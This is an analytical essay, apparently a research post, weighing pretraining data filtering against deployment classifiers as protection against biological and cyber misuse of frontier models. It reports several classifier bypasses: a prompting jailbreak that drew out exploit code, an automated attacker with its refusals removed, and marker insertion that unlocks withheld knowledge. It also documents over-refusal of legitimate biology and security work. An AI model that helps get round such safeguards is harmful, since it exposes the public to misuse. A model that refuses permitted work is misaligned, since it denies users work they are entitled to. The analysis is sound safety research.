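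| Group | Average score | Uplift over the internet group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 acceptable and one of 5 or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8, but Anthropic judged it too close to that limit to rule out the model having reached the threshold. The data would not have supported much more confidence, because each group's average has a margin of 11 to 13 points. At the extremes of the margins for Opus 4 and the internet group, the uplift could be anywhere from 1.3 to 6.3. An uplift of 5 was also impossible on this measure, because a group with perfect plans would have scored only four times the internet group's 25%.

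Other tests gave mixed results. Deloitte's specialists found substantially increased risk in parts of the process, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On long virology tasks that require tools and many steps, Opus 4 scored 0.83 and 0.72, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.64. A score above 0.8 counts as evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, one fewer than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 and below the 27 that would have caused concern.

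A commenter in an online discussion of filtering wrote that Anthropic had filtered weapons-related text from Opus 4's training data specifically to bring the model below this threshold, and that it did not end up conclusively below it. If true, this would be the most relevant evidence on e, but Anthropic's documents do not confirm the claim. Anthropic names no hazardous subject as a target of its filtering in Opus 4's system card or in the later one for the 5.1 models. No data filter appears among the deployment measures in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) or in a risk report it published in February 2026, though one section of the later report is redacted.

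The test results fit the commenter's account but are weak support for it. A narrow filter would hold down a model's score on weapons facts while its planning and tool use kept improving, and Opus 4's scores show that pattern. But Anthropic considers the 33-question test unreliable because people graded it by hand. Anthropic also gave its models search tools for knowledge tests, which would hide part of a filter's effect.

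Even if the story is true, the filter may still have had some effect. No unfiltered Opus 4 exists for comparison, and one might have scored well above 2.8. The story would show that filtering a frontier model's training data did not give its developer enough confidence to do without stronger safeguards.

The later Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.912 on the second virology task, compared with 0.72 for Opus 4. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial with Opus 4.6, because it now reserves that expensive test for models below the frontier that might need fewer safeguards. In the February report, Anthropic was still significantly uncertain how much risk even Opus 4 posed. It gave three reasons: it does not know how skilled attackers are, experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge (practical skill that written instructions do not convey), and it can test only harmless stand-ins for the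 real tasks. These doubts also apply to e, which depends on how far above the threshold the unfiltered model would be.

### Why Anthropic chose classifiers over filtering

Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards against misuse at Anthropic, explained on X in 2026 why the company had decided against filtering out training data on chemical and biological weapons. Wei granted that if a model lacks the dangerous knowledge, the company need not worry about users tricking it into answering or thieves stealing its weights, a benefit that is hard to get any other way.

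Wei said that removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on what the models could do. Anthropic expected this problem to get worse as models do more of their own research. It also tried filtering data relevant to such research, but still did not get enough assurance. Broader filtering gave mixed results. More research might have improved them, but Wei thought an effective filter would probably have to remove so much biology and chemistry that the models became much less useful to scientists. Anthropic preferred classifiers, which it can update whenever someone finds a way around them. Wei said filtering might still suit subjects with little legitimate use.

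Chen and colleagues' 2025 report gave a more favourable impression of filtering at the same company, but the two accounts are compatible. Removing a third of a model's above-chance score on weapons questions is a good research result, but a team that has to keep a frontier model below a threshold could reasonably be disappointed that two thirds remains.

Kyle O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, welcomed Wei's account but wanted more evidence before anyone changed their mind over it. Anthropic has not published the tests behind it. O'Brien asked how carefully the company had built its filters, whether it replaced the removed documents with harmless ones on related subjects, and how much legitimate knowledge was lost for each reduction in dangerous ability. O'Brien also asked whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones. In O'Brien's own experiments,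 replacing the removed text with general biology prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

The most important of O'Brien's questions for e is what kind of test Anthropic used. If it used exams, its results conflict with those of *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models fell to about chance on the cloze questions, and one of the two filters was probably much better than the other. If it gave models long practical tasks with search tools, the results do not conflict, because *Deep Ignorance* did not test its models that way. Wei's remarks about models doing their own research suggest that Anthropic used practical tasks, but they do not settle the question.

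Outsiders can't check, because developers disclose little about pretraining. Stella Biderman of the research group EleutherAI, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), said of the large companies, "They could absolutely do this, and who knows if they do it." OpenAI is a partial exception, since it says it filtered hazardous biology from the training data of its open-weight model gpt-oss. Anthropic also has a commercial reason to keep biology in its models. In February 2026 one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 exemptions from the classifiers. This commercial interest doesn't make Wei's account wrong, since the value of such customers is part of the stated reason, but it is a reason to want the data.

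Wei's comparison also assumes that the classifiers are running. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, they did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed them, until April 2026. Data filtering is finished before a model is deployed, so it cannot lapse in this way. For a closed model, e should therefore include the harm a filter would avert when other protections lapse, as well as when an attacker defeats them.

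### How filtering can improve with scale and still fail at the frontier

Filtering had a larger effect on larger models in every experiment that compared sizes, including Rathi and Radford's work on medical text and the protein study. But Anthropic, which has far larger models, found the effect too small.

The small-model experiments measure the gap between a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one. The gap widens with size mainly because the unfiltered model improves faster, but the filtered model usually improves too. A capability threshold is a fixed level, so a filtered model that keeps improving may eventually reach it, though at a larger size than the unfiltered model would.

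The protein results give a rough idea of how much filtering delays a model's progress. A filtered model that improves 36% as fast as an unfiltered one needs almost three tenfold increases in size to gain what the unfiltered model gains in one. At 60%, the top of the margin of error, it needs fewer than two. These figures assume steady improvement, which the data only loosely support. A long delay could be enough for a company whose models trail the frontier, but it helps little if a company's unfiltered model would already be several generations past the threshold.

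The filter's width also matters. Glarou and Jaggi's medical filter removed 20% of the corpus, and the protein researchers removed every viral protein. Filters this wide leave the model little relevant data to learn from. A developer that wants to sell its model to biologists would choose a much narrower filter, as Anthropic first did, and the favourable scaling results are weak evidence about narrow filters.

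Text prediction and exams mostly measure whether the model has learned the material, but Anthropic's threshold concerns how far a person gets with the model's help. That person can use a search engine, ask follow-up questions and correct mistakes. So a filter could cut the model's recall by a large fraction but reduce its usefulness to that person by much less.

### Plausible values of e

Nobody has published a measurement of e for a frontier model, so any range for it is a judgment. The two questions are whether the filter keeps the model below the threshold for people who use it as released, and how much of the harm would come from people who get hold of a restored copy.

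If the unfiltered model would land just above the threshold, 0.1 to 0.6 is a reasonable range for the probability that filtering would keep a closed model below it. The top of the range assumes that a broad filter would work about as well as the protein filter, which removed about 64% of the gain on viral proteins, and that search tools would restore little of the lost capability. Test scores are only a rough guide to the harm averted. The bottom reflects Wei's account of narrow filters and the possibility that Opus 4 was a filtered model.

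If the unfiltered model would be far above the threshold, e is probably below 0.15, because the filter would have to offset several generations of progress. Much of that progress is in planning and tool use, which models do not learn from virology papers.

The filter's estimated effect should be reduced further for open-weight models, because some attackers will restore the filtered knowledge or download a copy in which someone else has restored it. If between a quarter and two thirds of the harm would come from people who never get such a copy, the estimated ranges shrink in proportion.

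| | Unfiltered model just above the threshold | Unfiltered model far above it |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.15 |
| Open-weight model | 0.03 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.1 |

A method like DETER could move the second row towards the first if its protection keeps growing with size.

The same model can belong in different columns for different thresholds. The most capable closed models are far above CB-1 but may be close to CB-2, and for CB-2 a developer should use the lower part of the range for a model just above a threshold. A corpus contains no instructions for a weapon nobody has made, so a model would have to work out how to make one through expert reasoning from general biology, which narrow filters leave in the corpus.

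Filtering can be at least as worthwhile for open-weight models despite their smaller values of e, because L is larger for them and p* depends on e multiplied by L. If e halved and L tripled, p* would fall by a third.

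## Estimating the cost of a false alarm

Filtering costs a developer C on every run, but on a false alarm it brings no safety benefit. To estimate C, the developer must add up the labour and computing that filtering takes, the value researchers and defenders would have got from the lost knowledge, and the business lost to rivals with unfiltered models.

C and L must count effects on the same people. L includes harm to the public, so C should include users' losses as well as the developer's lost revenue. The distinction matters most for customers who leave. When a biologist switches to a rival's unfiltered model, the developer loses the whole subscription, but society loses only the difference in quality between the two models.

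### Costs of every filtered run

Computing is a small part of these costs. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering took 0.83% of the computation used for training. O'Brien and colleagues used about 70% of that to build the filter, which a developer does only once, and the rest to scan the corpus, which a developer repeats for each new corpus.

Labour probably costs more. Staff have to define the forget domain, collect examples, read samples of what the filter removed and train small pilot models. The pilots are needed because a classifier that does well on test documents may still filter poorly, as Anthropic's best one did. The WMDP project's datasets and exams cost over $200,000, which gives an idea of the price of expert labelling. A developer also needs examples in every language in its corpus. The classifier in *Deep Ignorance* was trained only on English text, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect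 that this is why it wrongly removed some translation exercises.

A company that filters every run can spread the cost of building the filter over all of them. A company that waits for a forecast still has to build the filter in advance and keep it up to date, because the forecast arrives shortly before the corpus is frozen. Filtering only when a forecast calls for it therefore avoids scanning costs and lost knowledge in the other runs, but saves little labour.

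### Costs that grow with the breadth of the filter

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives three reasons why large training sets are difficult to filter: high costs, filtering errors and damage to the quality of the dataset. The last two depend on how much the filter removes. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter that removed the most data was also the cheapest to run, because it used only the blocklist. A developer that saves money on the filter can therefore end up with a less knowledgeable model.

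O'Brien and colleagues printed a random sample of the documents that their two-stage filter removed from the last stretch of pretraining. It included:

- a news story about oil prices during the Omicron wave of Covid
- the Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short
- a programmer's question about protecting software from reverse engineering
- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease
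- a report on immune cells that attack transplanted lungs
- a worked answer on modifying amoxicillin to defeat resistant bacteria

Losing the first two does almost no harm, because the corpus contains plenty of other text about oil and basketball. Losing the documents on Crohn's disease, transplants and amoxicillin is more serious, since there are fewer like them and the people who need them are doctors and biologists. A filter's error rate is therefore a poor guide to C unless the developer also checks which subjects the errors affect.

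Even correctly flagged documents contain harmless material. When Rathi and Radford filtered for medicine, their classifier flagged 18% of documents, but only half the tokens in those documents were medical. Filtering individual tokens instead of whole documents keeps much of the other half.

Even when a filter works as intended, the model loses some ability in subjects close to the filtered one. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiment with a medical filter, that subject was biology. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, the researchers sorted viruses into nested groups, from all viruses down to influenza A alone. Most of the damage from filtering was to predictions about human-infecting viruses that the researchers did not class as pathogens of concern. That group includes much of what medical virologists study.

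The capability lost also depends on the model's size. In the protein study, filtering significantly worsened predictions of how mutations affect viral proteins only in the two largest models, by 0.068 at 650 million parameters and 0.124 at 3 billion. A small model would not have learned much specialist biology anyway. A company's cheaper runs, which are the most likely to be false alarms, may therefore lose the least.

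### Why general benchmarks do not settle the matter

Researchers who filter training data often report no measurable loss of general ability. That is reassuring for most users, but specialists may lose a great deal without noticeably changing the average.

Virology is one of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam, so a filter that lowered a model's virology score by 20 points and changed nothing else would lower the average over subjects by about a third of a point. O'Brien and colleagues' average over four general tests differed by more than that between filters, partly by chance.

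They also checked for damage to particular subjects by splitting MMLU into two parts, one with the 53 subjects outside biology and the other with high-school and college biology. They left virology and medical genetics out of both because these overlap with the exam on hazardous knowledge. This was reasonable for their purpose, but as a result neither measure of retained knowledge covers the subjects that filtering is most likely to damage.

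The averages in the protein study can be misleading. For the 3-billion-parameter model, the drop of 0.124 on the 31 viral datasets shrinks to less than 0.02 when averaged with the 186 non-viral ones. The viral average also combines very different results. The drop was 0.342 for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and only 0.018 for the influenza family, so the filter would matter much more to an HIV researcher than to an influenza researcher.

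These tests also used models too weak to help a specialist. An unfiltered model that answers 45% of MMLU questions correctly is not much use in a virology laboratory, so removing its virology knowledge does little harm. Filtering a frontier model's training data in the same way could remove abilities that professionals pay for.

A developer can measure how much use is at stake by counting the requests in its logs for each affected subject. Outsiders have only rougher evidence. Anthropic grants life science companies exemptions from its classifiers, which suggests considerable demand from biologists but does not show what they use the model for. The sample of removed documents gives some idea of the tasks at risk, such as reviewing the causes of a disease, interpreting laboratory data and improving a drug.

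Security workers may lose more from a filter aimed at their field than biologists would from one aimed at theirs. A defender checking whether an attack would work on a company's network needs much the same knowledge as the attacker, while much useful work in biology doesn't involve the methods for making a pathogen more dangerous.

### Replacing what the filter removes

The easiest way to lower C is to replace the filtered documents with harmless ones from the same field, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so that the model still learns technical language and general biology.

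The MMLU results suggest that replacing removed documents with approved science helps. The unfiltered model scored 44.9%. Two models filtered with the blocklist alone in the final stretch of training both scored 43.2%. Two others, for which the researchers replaced the documents removed in that stretch with approved science, scored 43.9% and 44.8%. The evidence is weak because the researchers trained only one model of each kind, and the second pair also had fewer documents removed to begin with.

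Replacing the filtered documents with other biology text preserves a model's general biology knowledge better than the specialized knowledge some researchers need. More text on cell biology does not teach a model about the virus a particular laboratory studies. A frontier developer may also already train on nearly all the good biology text it can find, in which case it would have to repeat documents or generate new ones.

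### Restoring the knowledge for vetted users

A developer can also release a filtered base model to the public and train a separate version on the removed material for vetted users. This eliminates most of C for anyone who passes the vetting.

In the protein study, restoration would be as cheap for a developer as for an attacker. Restoration slightly worsened predictions on non-viral proteins, by less than a tenth as much as it improved them on viral ones.

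Language models may be harder to restore, because a developer would face the same resistance to further training that the attacks in *Deep Ignorance* met. But the developer has better material than an attacker. Those attacks used 24,453 papers, whereas the blocklist alone removed about 34 million documents from the main corpus, and the developer can keep them all.

Rathi and Radford argue that a developer could teach a model the removed content fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still find it expensive. They found that filtering was about ten times less effective when it started 40% of the way through training, which shows how much a model learns from early exposure. This supports their argument only indirectly, because a developer restoring the knowledge would add it at the end of training.

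Roland and colleagues tested restoration with models of 800 million parameters. They trained a base model on general text, then trained it further on one removed subject at a time, mixed with general text to preserve its other abilities. In one variant they changed only an adapter, a small set of added parameters, and left the base model unchanged. The adapted models performed about as well as models trained from scratch on general text plus that subject, and the whole procedure took no more computation than one ordinary training run.

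Adapters also save on hosting, since one base model can serve every group of users. However, performance generally fell when several adapters were active at once, which would be a problem for a customer with a legitimate need for both virology and cybersecurity. Each subject also had only about 40 million tokens of text, and the researchers warn that adapters may do worse when there is more to learn.

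Some costs remain. Students, small laboratories and independent security researchers may never apply for access, or may fail the vetting because they have no institution behind them. The restored version is also as dangerous as an unfiltered model, so the developer has to protect its weights from theft and screen its users.

### Keeping hazardous knowledge in a detachable part

Roland and colleagues' main proposal, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), avoids the separate training stage. They start with an ordinary language model and add a module, a small block of parameters, to each layer for every hazardous subject.

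When the model trains on a batch of virology text, it uses its main network together with the virology module. The training procedure always adjusts the module but adjusts the main network only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment), so most of the specialist knowledge ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the procedure adjusts the main network and occasionally switches on a random module, so that the network learns to work with or without one. After training, the developer removes the virology module from the public version and keeps it in the version for vetted virologists.

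The performance score is the fraction of an ordinary training run's computation needed to produce an equally good model. A score of 1 means no loss in performance, and 0.6 means the model predicts text as well as an ordinary one trained with 60% of the computation.

In a first test on children's stories, with story topics standing in for hazardous subjects, GRAM scored 0.94 on the general material and 0.95 on the topics it was meant to keep. Separately filtered models scored 0.96 on both. In the main test, the researchers trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and 160 million on the four specialist subjects from their filtering tests. GRAM again came close to the filtered models, and it needed only one training run, whereas filtering needed five, one for each combination of subjects the researchers wanted to offer. Using several GRAM modules together did not weaken the model, whereas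 using several adapters did.

GRAM also tolerates incomplete labels. With only half the data labelled, filtered models learned the hazardous subjects from the unlabelled half and scored 0.85 on them, while GRAM with the modules removed scored 0.60 (lower is better). This is probably because once a module has specialised in virology, unlabelled virology text mostly trains that module too.

GRAM's main attraction for a developer worried about false alarms is that it postpones the decision. The developer can train the whole model, test it with the modules attached, and detach them only if the complete model is too dangerous. If it isn't, the only downside is the small overhead of training this way. The developer also learns whether filtering would have been a false alarm, which it could not learn with an ordinary filter.

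GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering as Roland and colleagues scaled their models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Frontier models are far larger, and the researchers do not know whether refusal training and other later stages of training would blur the separation. They tried to restore the removed subjects with only about half a million tokens of further training, and they expect that much more would bring partial recovery, as with filtered models. They caution that clean separation may be impossible where hazardous and useful skills overlap heavily.

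The developer also gives up some protection, because a thief who steals the complete model gets the hazardous knowledge in the modules, which a filtered model would not contain. Before an open-weight release, the developer can delete the modules, and the published model should then be about as safe as a filtered one.

### Tying the knowledge to a marker

In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) propose Token Inoculation, which leaves the hazardous knowledge in the model and tries to control when the model outputs it. They argue that a model refuses more precisely if it has learned the material it is refusing.

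They continued pretraining finished models on 5,000 sensitive biology papers mixed with general text. They scored each sentence by how much closer its wording was to a list of terms about manipulating organisms than to clinical terms, and inserted a special marker before the 40% of sentences rated most hazardous. They then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker placed just before the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions with a refusal and no marker. The public version never receives the marker, so it refuses. Typing the marker into a question did not unlock the answers, and the model refused slightly more often.

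The table compares their main model, which has 14 billion parameters, with the same model after ordinary refusal training. The general score covers biology, virology and non-scientific subjects.

| | Hazardous biology | General score | Harmless virology questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either method | 79.2% | 79.7% | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.9% | 47.9% | 97 of 166 |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% | 33 of 166 |

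Scores on hazardous biology can fall below the 25% expected from guessing because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Token Inoculation did much less collateral damage than ordinary refusal training, but the model trained with it still refused a fifth of harmless virology questions. It refused 30% when it had to write its own answers instead of choosing from options. The method also worked less well on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, whose general score fell from 71.9% to 56.2%.

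To test their explanation, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the hazardous answers in the fine-tuning data were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones. Rathi and Radford found that removing medical tokens made refusal training work better, which seems to conflict with this result, but their models only had to tell medical questions from ordinary ones. In their tests, models trained with token filtering were much worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model may therefore easily learn to refuse a whole subject but struggle to separate that subject's harmless questions from its dangerous ones, which adds to C.

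Token Inoculation leaves the knowledge in the weights, so it lacks a filter's main protection. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps the weights private, and say that an open-weight release would need other defences. Anyone who stole the weights could unlock the knowledge by inserting the marker where the company's own software would. A developer that uses this method is following the policy of relying on deployment safeguards, with more selective refusals. Since the method works on a finished model, the developer can at least wait for test results before applying it.

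### A worked example

Suppose a company plans a $100 million training run. It expects the model to be worth $500 million over its life, counting the company's profits and the benefits to users. Work in virology and infectious disease accounts for 0.5% of that value, and work in other biology, medicine and chemistry accounts for 8%.

Filtering takes $0.8 million of computing, from the 0.83% in *Deep Ignorance*, and $1.7 million of staff time and expert labelling. Together that is 0.5% of the model's value. The other inputs are guesses, and a real company would replace them with figures from its usage logs and pilot models:

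- A narrow filter destroys 30% of the value in virology and infectious disease and 1% in the rest of the life sciences.
- A broad filter destroys 70% and 10%, plus 0.3% of the value of all other uses.
- Some life science customers then leave altogether, taking 2% of the remaining value in their field with the narrow filter and 15% with the broad one.
- A restored version for vetted users costs $1.5 million and recovers 70% of the life science losses.

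| Cost, as a share of the model's value | Narrow filter | Broad filter | Broad filter and restored version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and running the filter | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Virology and infectious disease | 0.15% | 0.35% | 0.11% |
| Other life sciences | 0.08% | 0.80% | 0.24% |
| All other uses | 0 | 0.27% | 0.27% |
| Customers who leave | 0.17% | 1.10% | 0.33% |
| Restored version | | | 0.30% |
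| **C** | **0.9%** | **3.0%** | **1.75%** |

The cost of a false alarm, C, is about $4.5 million for the narrow filter and $15 million for the broad one. More than half of the narrow filter's cost is the fixed expense of filtering at all, so a company that has already built the filter for another model would pay much less. Most of the broad filter's cost is lost business and science. The restored version nearly halves that cost, but it would not be worth making for the narrow filter, whose life science losses are only 0.4%.

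The result depends most on who the company's customers are. If the life sciences made up 30% of the model's value, the broad filter would cost almost 9%. For a model that people use mainly for writing software, with 2% of its value in the life sciences, it would cost about 1.3%.

The estimate also depends on whose losses are counted. Lost customers account for over a third of the broad filter's cost to the company. If a rival's unfiltered model serves those customers almost as well, the world loses very little when they switch, and C falls to about 2% when it counts losses to the world instead of the company.

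If GRAM's overhead were 6% of training computation, as the score of 0.94 on children's stories suggests, it would cost the company $6 million, or 1.2% of the model's value, in addition to the cost of labelling. That is more than the whole cost of the narrow filter. But the company would pay the remaining costs in the table only if tests showed that it had to detach the modules, and in a false alarm it would keep all its biology customers.

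## Estimating the cost of a miss

A miss costs the developer money even before anyone misuses the model. The developer has to delay the release, restrict it or pay for stronger safeguards, and cautious safeguards block legitimate users. If an attacker then defeats the safeguards or steals the weights, most of the harm falls on the public. L is the sum of these losses, measured against a model that stays below the threshold.

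Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 provides figures for several of these costs. Outsiders can't tell whether it was a miss in the strict sense, because Anthropic has not disclosed whether it filtered hazardous data. But Anthropic treated the model as past CB-1 and close to CB-2, and took the steps a developer would take after a miss. These costs begin as soon as a developer can no longer rule out a crossing, which is why Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards after the inconclusive Opus 4 trial.

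### One model in two versions

Anthropic released both versions, which have the same weights, on June 9. Mythos 5 went only to a small group of vetted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending critical software. Everyone else got Fable 5, whose classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI, and distillation (training another model on Fable's answers). When a classifier flags a request in one of Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Businesses that use the model through their own software get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback.

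Anthropic launched the model with very broad classifiers rather than hold it back until they were more precise, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months. In the month before the release, it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on cyber safeguards. Business customers also gave up some privacy. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic keeps their data for 30 days when they use models of this class, so that it can look for malicious activity.

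The developer should leave the cost of classifiers that cover distillation and rivals' AI research out of L, because a data filter has no effect on either.

### How often the classifiers intervened

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. They triggered much more often on technical work. The table combines the launch figure with others from Anthropic's system cards and one from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis, which *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports.

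| Setting | Model | How often the classifiers intervened |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use at launch | Fable 5 | Under 5% of sessions |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | Fable 5 | About 8% of tasks, mostly science questions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding tasks | Fable 5 | 20.9% of trials |
| ExploitBench, attacks on a browser engine | Fable 5 | 407 of 410 attempts |
| FrontierBench, hard science and engineering tasks | Fable 5 | 42% of requests, in 26% of trials |
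| FrontierBench | Opus 5 | 5% of requests, in 4% of trials |

Another independent tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions. Some professions therefore lose almost all use of the new model, even though the average is low.

The Terminal-Bench scores give an idea of how much the interventions reduced performance. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, while Mythos 5, the same model without the classifiers, scored 88.0%. The older Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 therefore lost about 70% of Mythos 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, although the classifiers intervened in only a fifth of the trials.

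Only the FrontierBench figures compare Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on the same tasks. Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July, costs half as much as Fable 5 and scored higher, at 44.4% against 33.7%. The fallbacks probably explain part of the gap, since Opus 4.8 scored only 18.7%.

Anthropic gave Opus 5 much the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 can search source code for security flaws, which developers need to do to fix their own software. It still can't search compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to target because they rarely have the source code. The new classifiers caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's did. In *Claude Opus 5*, his commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz called this a great trade for anyone who can accept slightly less than complete protection, and asked why Anthropic couldn't make the same change to Fable 5.

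Biology also accounts for some of the difference. Anthropic judged Opus 5 to be further from CB-2 than Mythos 5 was, so it gave Opus 5 only the biology protections it already used for Opus 4.8. FrontierBench includes computational biology, where Fable 5's much broader classifier would often have been triggered.

Classifiers block less legitimate work as a developer refines them. In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and cut biology fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by letting through health and teaching questions. Fable 5 still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so drug developers can't use it for their main work. Anthropic gives an example of why harmful and beneficial work in these subjects is hard to separate. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic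 parts of snake venom.

### The June withdrawal

Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) reported that on June 12, three days after the release, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from both models. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

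Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit the flaw. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* appeared, so this account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in presenting the bypass as minor.

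Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, it was not clear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

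Customers could use Fable 5 for only about three of the first 22 days after its release. Anthropic released its successor, Fable 5.1, in September, so the withdrawal lasted roughly a fifth of the time between the two releases.

A biology filter would not have prevented the order, because the bypass concerned software. Even a cyber filter might not have removed the behaviour in the report, since Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The order did not cover those weaker models, which suggests that officials were reacting to the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards restrict rather than to that one behaviour. If so, a developer whose model stayed clearly below the threshold would be less likely to receive such an order, and the expected cost of a withdrawal belongs in L.

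### Failed safeguards and stolen weights

The most detailed tests of Fable 5's safeguards concern cyber attacks. Anthropic built an automated attacker from one of its own models, with the refusals removed, and had it try to get safeguarded models to carry out short offensive tasks. The attacker succeeded on 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5.

Human attackers also had some success. The UK AI Security Institute got answers to single questions about cyber attacks within a few hours. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but not reliably a whole one. A public competition against similar safeguards drew about 100,000 attempts and produced two narrow bypasses, both on simpler tasks. Competitors could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block, so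 the result somewhat overstates the safeguards' strength. Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but a real attacker may have months.

Classifiers don't help if someone steals the weights. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, but it did not believe such states were making this a priority.

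In a planning exercise, six PhD biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours with Mythos 5 to design a defence for rice against an engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The groups were small and the problem was defensive. In a separate trial, five teams used the model to help plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Mythos 5 can stand in for some scarce expertise, but it doesn't make an attack easy.

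An attacker doesn't need to steal the weights of an open-weight model. After the Amazon report, Anthropic had a better classifier running within weeks. A developer that has published its weights can't fix a miss this way, because it can't recall the copies. Its best chance is to find the miss before release and keep the weights private, giving up the benefits of an open release. It can also limit the loss by retraining on a filtered corpus, which costs nearly as much as another full run, or by unlearning (deleting knowledge from the finished model), though the effects of unlearning rarely last.

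### Whether other dangerous models make a miss cheaper

Critics of costly precautions argue that L should count only marginal risk, meaning harm that would not have happened anyway, because an attacker who already has one capable model gains little from another. Anthropic relied on this reasoning in June. Its tests showed that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon had reported Fable 5 finding, and it concluded that the bypass had given nobody a new ability. It is now working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for rating jailbreaks. One of the four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.

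Crossing a threshold doesn't show that a model adds much to what attackers already have. The 2025 frameworks measured a model's help against older baselines, so a model could cross the threshold even if its competitors already offered the same help.

The size and duration of a model's lead both matter. On ExploitBench, Mythos 5 produced 132 complete exploits in 410 attempts, while Opus 4.8 produced 2. An attacker who got past Fable 5's safeguards in June would have gained a great deal. Six weeks later, Anthropic released Opus 5, which produced 99 complete exploits. A model that reaches the same level after several others adds much less than the first.

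This only follows if the later model is as well protected as the earlier ones. Suppose nine closed models have crossed the threshold, all running behind good classifiers, and the tenth has open weights. The tenth gives attackers something the others don't, so it counts as the first when estimating L. Its developer could easily overlook this, because open-weight models trail closed ones by months and will usually cross a threshold after several closed models have.

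Weak safeguards on a closed model have a similar effect. Attackers look for the easiest route, and Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded more than ten times as often against Opus 4.7 as against Fable 5. If a company released a model as capable as Fable 5 with safeguards no stronger than Opus 4.7's, that model would become the easiest source of help, even if it were the tenth model to reach that level.

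Existing models also do not reduce L at a higher threshold that none of them has reached. A company may release the tenth model past CB-1 and find that it is also the first past CB-2.

The argument also assumes that other developers' choices are fixed. If ten companies each expect the other nine to release an unfiltered model, each finds that its own L is small, and none filters. Together they cause all the harm that each left out of its estimate. The reasoning is sound for a small company that cannot influence the rest of the industry, but weaker for a large one whose practices others copy.

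### A worked example

Take the company from the estimate of C, with a $100 million training run and a model worth $500 million to the company and its users. The example assumes:

- The model earns its value evenly over a year. When users lose access to it, an older model gives them half the value.
- Extra safeguards and weight security cost $10 million for the first closed model to cross and $5 million for the tenth, whose developer can copy known methods.
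- The first closed model's classifiers send all life science requests to an older model for three months. After that, an update cuts those fallbacks by 85%. The tenth model starts with the better classifiers.
- The first closed model has a 10% chance of a 19-day withdrawal, and later ones have none.
- An attack would kill 100,000 people. At $10 million for each death, the loss is $1 trillion.
- With no protection, the first model to cross adds 1 in 1,000 to the chance of such an attack. A closed model's safeguards and security stop 95% of that, a figure borrowed from the automated cyber test because there is no better one for biology.
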